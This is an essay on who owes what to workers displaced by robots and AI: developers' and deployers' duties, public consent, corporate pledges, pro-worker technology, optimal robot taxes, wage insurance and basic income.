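Many engineers would say that refusing to build a robot is pointless because somebody else will build it. According to Marshall, Michele Loi thinks society should be cautious about such technology but that individual roboticists have no responsibility to hold back, because doing so would make little difference. Marshall objects that Loi gives little analysis to support this and may be contradicting the major ethical theories.

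The objection that someone else would build the robot anyway excuses little. An engineer may have a fair reason to carry on, like International Harvester with its cotton picker, but can still influence the design and warn the people it will affect. A thief can't defend selling a stolen bicycle by saying that another thief would have sold it, but comparing the engineer to the thief assumes that building the robot is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

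In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of automatic control, wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union, to warn of mass unemployment from automation. He offered to help the union whether it wanted a share of the profits from the machines or wanted to suppress the machines. He thought that staying out of the field would only leave it to people less friendly to labour.

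A developer can also say that it only sells the robot, and the customer decides whether to dismiss anyone. This argument is fair for a company whose motors go into wheelchairs as well as warehouse robots, but much less convincing from one that calculates in its brochure how many cleaners the buyer can do without. Waymo can't use the argument where it runs its own taxi service, because it is both developer and deployer there. A customer's blame for treating workers badly also doesn't reduce the developer's.

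The objection that supporting displaced workers is the state's job is harder to answer. A state can help everyone on the same terms, whereas if workers relied on companies' goodwill, their income would depend on which company built the machine that replaced them. Golemon, Allhoff and Broy give the task to government in *Supply Chains, Work Alternatives, and Autonomous Vehicles*. They expect self-driving trucks to lower prices for most people but leave the drivers who lose their livelihoods much worse off. They recommend "work alternatives", meaning policies that let people live decently even if they can't work because a machine has taken their job.

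If a state did this, developers would have little if any duty to replace lost income. But many states don't, and American app drivers, for example, usually have no unemployment insurance. A company that says welfare is the state's job should at least not lobby against the taxes that would pay for it. It also has duties that no government can carry out for it, such as telling workers what their recordings are for.

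### Whether the public has to agree

Even generous compensation leaves open who had the right to make the decision. In his part of the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that the public would demand a say if a politician announced a plan to change society radically. Robot engineers may change it as much without asking anyone. He adds that engineers and their funders are overwhelmingly men from a fairly narrow range of backgrounds, which makes it more doubtful that they have a democratic mandate.

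A passenger who orders a robotaxi agrees only to the ride, just as a tailor who wears a camera agrees only to the recording. Developers therefore can't treat a customer's payment as consent to anything more.

The demand for consent is impractical if it applies to every invention. When John Rust licked a nail in 1927 and got the idea for his cotton picker, he couldn't have told voters what the machine would do to the South. It is more reasonable to ask for consent when a machine is about to go into wide use. Rajendran (2023), in *We need to discuss what jobs robots should do*, wants society to discuss whether to meet its need for workers through automation, migration or a higher birth rate. Massachusetts had this kind of debate about robotaxis before they arrived, because they needed the state's permission.

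A public vote might not protect the people who lose their jobs, because passengers outnumber drivers and could outvote them. Even if the vote made robotaxis legitimate, the drivers might still be owed something. The argument from consent also applies to language models, which companies released without asking voters either.

### Dividing the duties

Developers usually know earliest what a machine will be able to do, while deployers know who does that work now. Governments can reach people who have no employer. The duties differ accordingly:

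| Duty | Developer | Deployer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee the harm | State which tasks the machine is meant to take over | Work out whose hours or jobs are at risk | Estimate losses by trade and region |
| Consult | Talk to the people who will work with the machine or train it | Negotiate before buying, while the plan can still change | Hold a public debate before a whole trade is at risk |
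| Give notice | Warn customers and unions of new abilities | Tell workers months ahead | Set a minimum period that covers contractors |
| Share the gains | Pay for recordings and other data | Pay severance, or cut hours without cutting pay | Tax the winners and support the losers |
| Design for assistance | Build machines that make workers more useful | Choose such machines where they do the job | Fund research that companies neglect |

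The duty to foresee harm should grow as a machine gets closer to the market, as with the tomato harvester. Frey and colleagues think legged robots could plausibly progress from walking to using social skills within 10 to 15 years, while earlier waves of automation took generations. They want governments to start training programmes in advance.

Consultation also works better early. Marshall cites Kim and Scheller-Wolf, who argue that managers should decide which tasks it is right to automate, and should give displaced workers a sense of purpose by letting them take part in the company's decisions. A cleaner would probably rather be consulted before the airport buys the robots than join a committee after it has dismissed her. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that as robots do more physical work, employers will depend less on workers and respond less to their needs,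 which is another reason to settle terms early.

### What the companies have promised

The best-known promises from AI and robotics companies are for training and research. Amazon, which builds and uses warehouse robots, promised $1.2 billion to train 300,000 of its employees by 2025, or about $4,000 each. In September 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Also in 2025, Anthropic began offering researchers grants of up to $50,000 to study AI's effects on the economy.

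None of these commitments compensates workers who lose their jobs. A driver who loses fares to a robotaxi could take OpenAI's course, but it wouldn't pay her car loan. OpenAI also benefits from teaching millions of people to use AI, because it sells AI. Tesla's Elon Musk has predicted a "universal high income" but hasn't promised to fund it.

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund a large experiment that gave 1,000 Americans $1,000 a month for three years, $36 million in all. The researchers chose people for their low incomes, not because a machine had replaced them, so the payments were a policy test rather than compensation. The severance that Las Vegas hotel workers can claim is compensation, but their union bargained for it and their employers pay it, not the companies that make the machines.

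A pledge would be worth more to workers if it specified who qualifies, how much they get and what they can do if the company doesn't pay. It would also help if the money, unlike the funding for the Rust brothers' foundation, didn't depend on future profits.

### Building machines that make workers more valuable

Companies could also reduce the number of people who need compensation by investing more in technology that makes human skills more valuable. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call such technology "pro-worker" and argue that companies invest too little in it, though they don't think automation is immoral.

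Few technologies clearly pass this test. New technology can make workers more productive at tasks they already do, improve existing machines, automate workers' tasks, or let less skilled people do skilled work ("expertise-levelling"). Each of these can lower the value of somebody's skills. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, only technology that creates new tasks for people is unambiguously pro-worker.

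They illustrate the choice with aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. One imaginary AI system watches through a camera on a hard hat and tells an untrained person what to do, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain a plane, until robots replace that person too. Another helps a qualified mechanic do more with her training by analysing her photographs and notes, suggesting tests, filling in the paperwork and setting practice problems. Either system could help an airline keep its planes flying, but the first would make the mechanic's training worthless.

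An assistant can still eliminate jobs. If it lets each of 100 mechanics do 25% more work, 80 of them can maintain the same number of planes. The airline will need all 100 only if it has more maintenance to do or finds new tasks for them. The assistant also learns from cases that experienced technicians have handled, and a developer could use the same cases to train a system that replaces them. Protection against "expertise theft", one of the nine policy directions listed by Acemoglu and colleagues, might also help the tailors who wore cameras.

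They argue that companies neglect pro-worker AI because leading firms expect to earn more from automation, and because many AI researchers see machines that surpass all human abilities as their field's highest goal. The remedies they propose include targeted investment in health care and education, more competition, a stronger voice for workers and a tax code that favours automation less.

This approach can help mechanics and electricians more than drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect AI to automate driving. A car can help its driver brake and park, but a robotaxi saves money by replacing the driver. A floor robot that a cleaner controls may make her day easier, as it did for Ana Hernandez, without making her skills worth more to an employer. Engineers therefore have a duty to design for assistance only when it would help the worker, and workers it can't help need something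 else.

### Why a government might tax robots

A tax on robots would raise their price and slow their spread. Bill Gates suggested one in 2017, partly to replace the tax revenue that governments lose when a machine takes over a job. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find this reason unconvincing. In their model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so the government has no lost revenue to replace. Their 2020 revision gives a different reason for a tax.

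Economists usually advise against taxing goods that firms use in production. Such a tax makes production less efficient, and under certain conditions a government can redistribute money at lower cost by taxing people directly. If it could set a separate fixed payment for each kind of worker, it could let firms buy as many robots as they wanted and share out the gains. But it can't set those payments, because the tax office can observe only what people earn and not how much they could earn.

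Suppose routine workers, whose jobs robots can do, earn $20 an hour, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive, earn $30. A routine worker earns $800 in a 40-hour week. If the government pays a generous benefit to people who earn $800, a non-routine worker can cut her week to under 27 hours and collect it too. The government has to keep the benefit low enough to prevent this.

Suppose a robot tax changes hourly wages to $21 for routine workers and $29 for non-routine workers. A routine worker then earns $840 in a 40-hour week, and a non-routine worker needs 29 hours to match it. This gives non-routine workers less reason to cut their hours and claim the benefit for low earners, so the government can make that benefit more generous. The tax also makes firms buy fewer robots and produce less, and the best rate balances that loss against the gain from a better benefit.

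Rebelo and colleagues then add time. Workers choose an occupation before they start work, stay in it for four decades and retire. Robots keep getting cheaper. The model gives these rates for a tax on buying robots:

| Scenario | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax starts in 2018, robot costs keep falling slowly | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Tax starts in 2018, robot costs fall as fast as computer prices did from 1995 to 2015 | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
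| Tax starts in 1988 | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0 |

For comparison, they estimate that existing American taxes on equipment and software amounted to a robot tax of about 3.8% before the 2017 tax reform and 1.8% after it.

The tax eventually disappears because the workers it helps will retire. People who chose routine work before robots became a threat can't undo that choice, so helping them doesn't draw anyone else into routine work. A generous benefit for people who haven't chosen yet would give them less reason to avoid it. In the model's best plan, 88% of new workers choose non-routine jobs in the first decade, compared with 71% under current policy.

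In the model, the government also announces in advance that it won't tax robots again to help routine workers, and it has to keep its word. In 2050 there will be new workers stuck in routine jobs, and the government will want to help them with another robot tax. If people expect that tax, fewer of them will avoid routine work.

That is harsh if the workers couldn't have known better. The model assumes they could, because everyone in it foresees how fast robots will improve, but the insurer's programmer chose a career that almost everybody considered safe from machines. The plan also requires enough non-routine work for people to move into. If young people, like the handloom weavers, had no safe trade to enter, the argument for ending the tax would be much weaker.

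### Why the best tax may be small

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also assume that income tax depends on what people earn, not on their occupation, but they do not model which tasks robots do. They show that, given some general assumptions about competitive markets, a government can work out the best tax on robots largely from how robots change wages at each level of the income distribution. For these wage changes, they use Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence from American local labour markets.

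*Should we tax robots?*, an MIT news report (Dizikes, 2022), gives the published estimate for a robot tax as 1–3.7% of a robot's value. The equivalent tax on trade is no more than 0.11%. Chinese imports had a similar effect on American wages, but they make up a much larger share of the economy, so a dollar of imports affects wages less than a dollar of robots.

The best tax rate on robots may even fall as robots spread and inequality grows. In an economy already full of robots, one more affects wages less, so discouraging it does less good. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

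In the office block example, such a tax would do little for the cleaners. If all $50,000 the owner spends on robots each year were taxable, a 3.7% tax would cost him $1,850, and he would still save more than $148,000 a year by replacing the cleaners. If the government gave the revenue to the cleaners, each would get $185 towards a loss of $8,000.

A small tax can change an owner's decision when robots are only slightly cheaper than workers. If the robots cost $196,000 a year and the cleaners $200,000, a 3.7% tax raises the cost of the robots to about $203,000, and the owner keeps the cleaners. He gives up a saving of $4,000, and the cleaners avoid losing $80,000. His saving could not have covered their losses, so this automation would have failed even the test of potential compensation, and preventing it is no great loss.

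Wages fall in both models, but anyone can find work at the going rate. The models leave out much of what makes displacement painful, such as spending a year looking for a job, losing a house or getting ill from the strain. Including these harms would probably raise the optimal tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes another problem that might raise it, which is that each firm ignores most of the damage its layoffs do to other firms' sales.

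Costinot and Werning also count only how many people end up at each level of well-being, not who they are. If a driver's income falls from $48,000 to $30,000 while a depot worker's rises from $30,000 to $48,000, their measure doesn't change. This is a reasonable way to measure inequality, but we can't use it to determine what the driver is owed.

A government that taxed robots would also have to define them. Rebelo and colleagues define a robot as anything that replaces routine workers and makes other workers more productive, including software, but a tax inspector can't easily check that. A tax might cover a self-driving floor scrubber but not an ordinary one that lets one cleaner do the work of three. According to Dizikes, European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but didn't enact it, while South Korea reduced its incentives for firms to use robots. Reducing incentives is simpler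 because a government already knows which purchases it subsidises.

### Manual workers, or anyone caught mid-career?

Neither model gives a reason to favour manual workers as such. Economists have traditionally classed many clerical jobs as routine, but cleaning and truck driving as non-routine manual work, because older machines couldn't do them. Under this classification, a policy for routine workers would do more for clerks than for the airport cleaner. Rebelo and colleagues mention a model by Uwe Thuemmel that treats non-routine manual workers as a separate group, and its figures are broadly consistent with theirs.

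Their argument for the tax applies to people who chose a trade before machines could do it and are now too late in their careers to switch. Both a 50-year-old driver and a 50-year-old secretary fit this description. A 20-year-old who takes up driving after robotaxis have reached her city fits it less well, unless driving was the only work she could get.

But the models do distinguish robots from language models, because they justify a tax on machines that widen the gap between low and high pay. Robots mostly threaten people who earn less than average, while language models threaten many who earn more. If a coding system lowered programmers' pay, it could narrow the gap, and taxing it would then protect people who are fairly well off. On this reasoning, the case for taxing robots is stronger than the case for taxing coding systems, even if the insurer's programmer is just as stuck as the driver.

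This gives the cleaner's defenders some support, but it depends on how much the replaced workers earn. It is a good reason to tax software that replaces poorly paid clerks, but no reason to tax a machine that replaces airline pilots.

### Wage insurance and cash

A robot tax is meant to protect wages before workers lose anything, while wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. The United States has tried wage insurance for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Workers aged 50 or over who earned less than $50,000 in their new job could receive half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

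Suppose the airport cleaner, who earned $640 a week, is over 50 and finds work washing dishes for $520. Wage insurance on these terms would pay her $60 a week, or about $3,100 a year. If the programmer's salary fell from $100,000 to $80,000, he would get nothing because his new job pays too much.

The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify for the American scheme with workers just too young. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers estimate that the scheme paid for itself, but Congress let the wider trade programme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

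A government could extend wage insurance to people displaced by machines, but it would often struggle to prove that a machine was the cause. It would do better to cover job losses from any cause, as Parr's approach suggests. An app driver would need a different version, because she keeps driving while her fares shrink. The government could use her tax returns to compare her earnings with those of earlier years.

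Wage insurance doesn't help a worker who finds no job. Unemployment benefit can support her for a while, and a basic income could do so indefinitely. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* considers a future in which machines drive wages down generally. It concludes that it would then be best to phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs, and to give them an income without requiring them to work. In that future, wage insurance would waste money by paying people to take jobs that hardly need doing.

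For now, most displaced workers can find other jobs, and a basic income would be an expensive way to help them. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, while paying $5,000 a year in wage insurance to a million displaced workers would cost $5 billion. In the experiment OpenAI helped fund, people who received $1,000 a month worked a little over an hour less each week than a comparison group, so cash on that scale doesn't seem to make many people stop working.

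Another advantage of cash is that it doesn't require a previous job. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer has no old wage to insure, and neither does an immigrant who would have started as an airport cleaner if the airport were still hiring. Severance and notice can't help them either. A government could pay them a benefit while they look for work, or pay employers to take on beginners.
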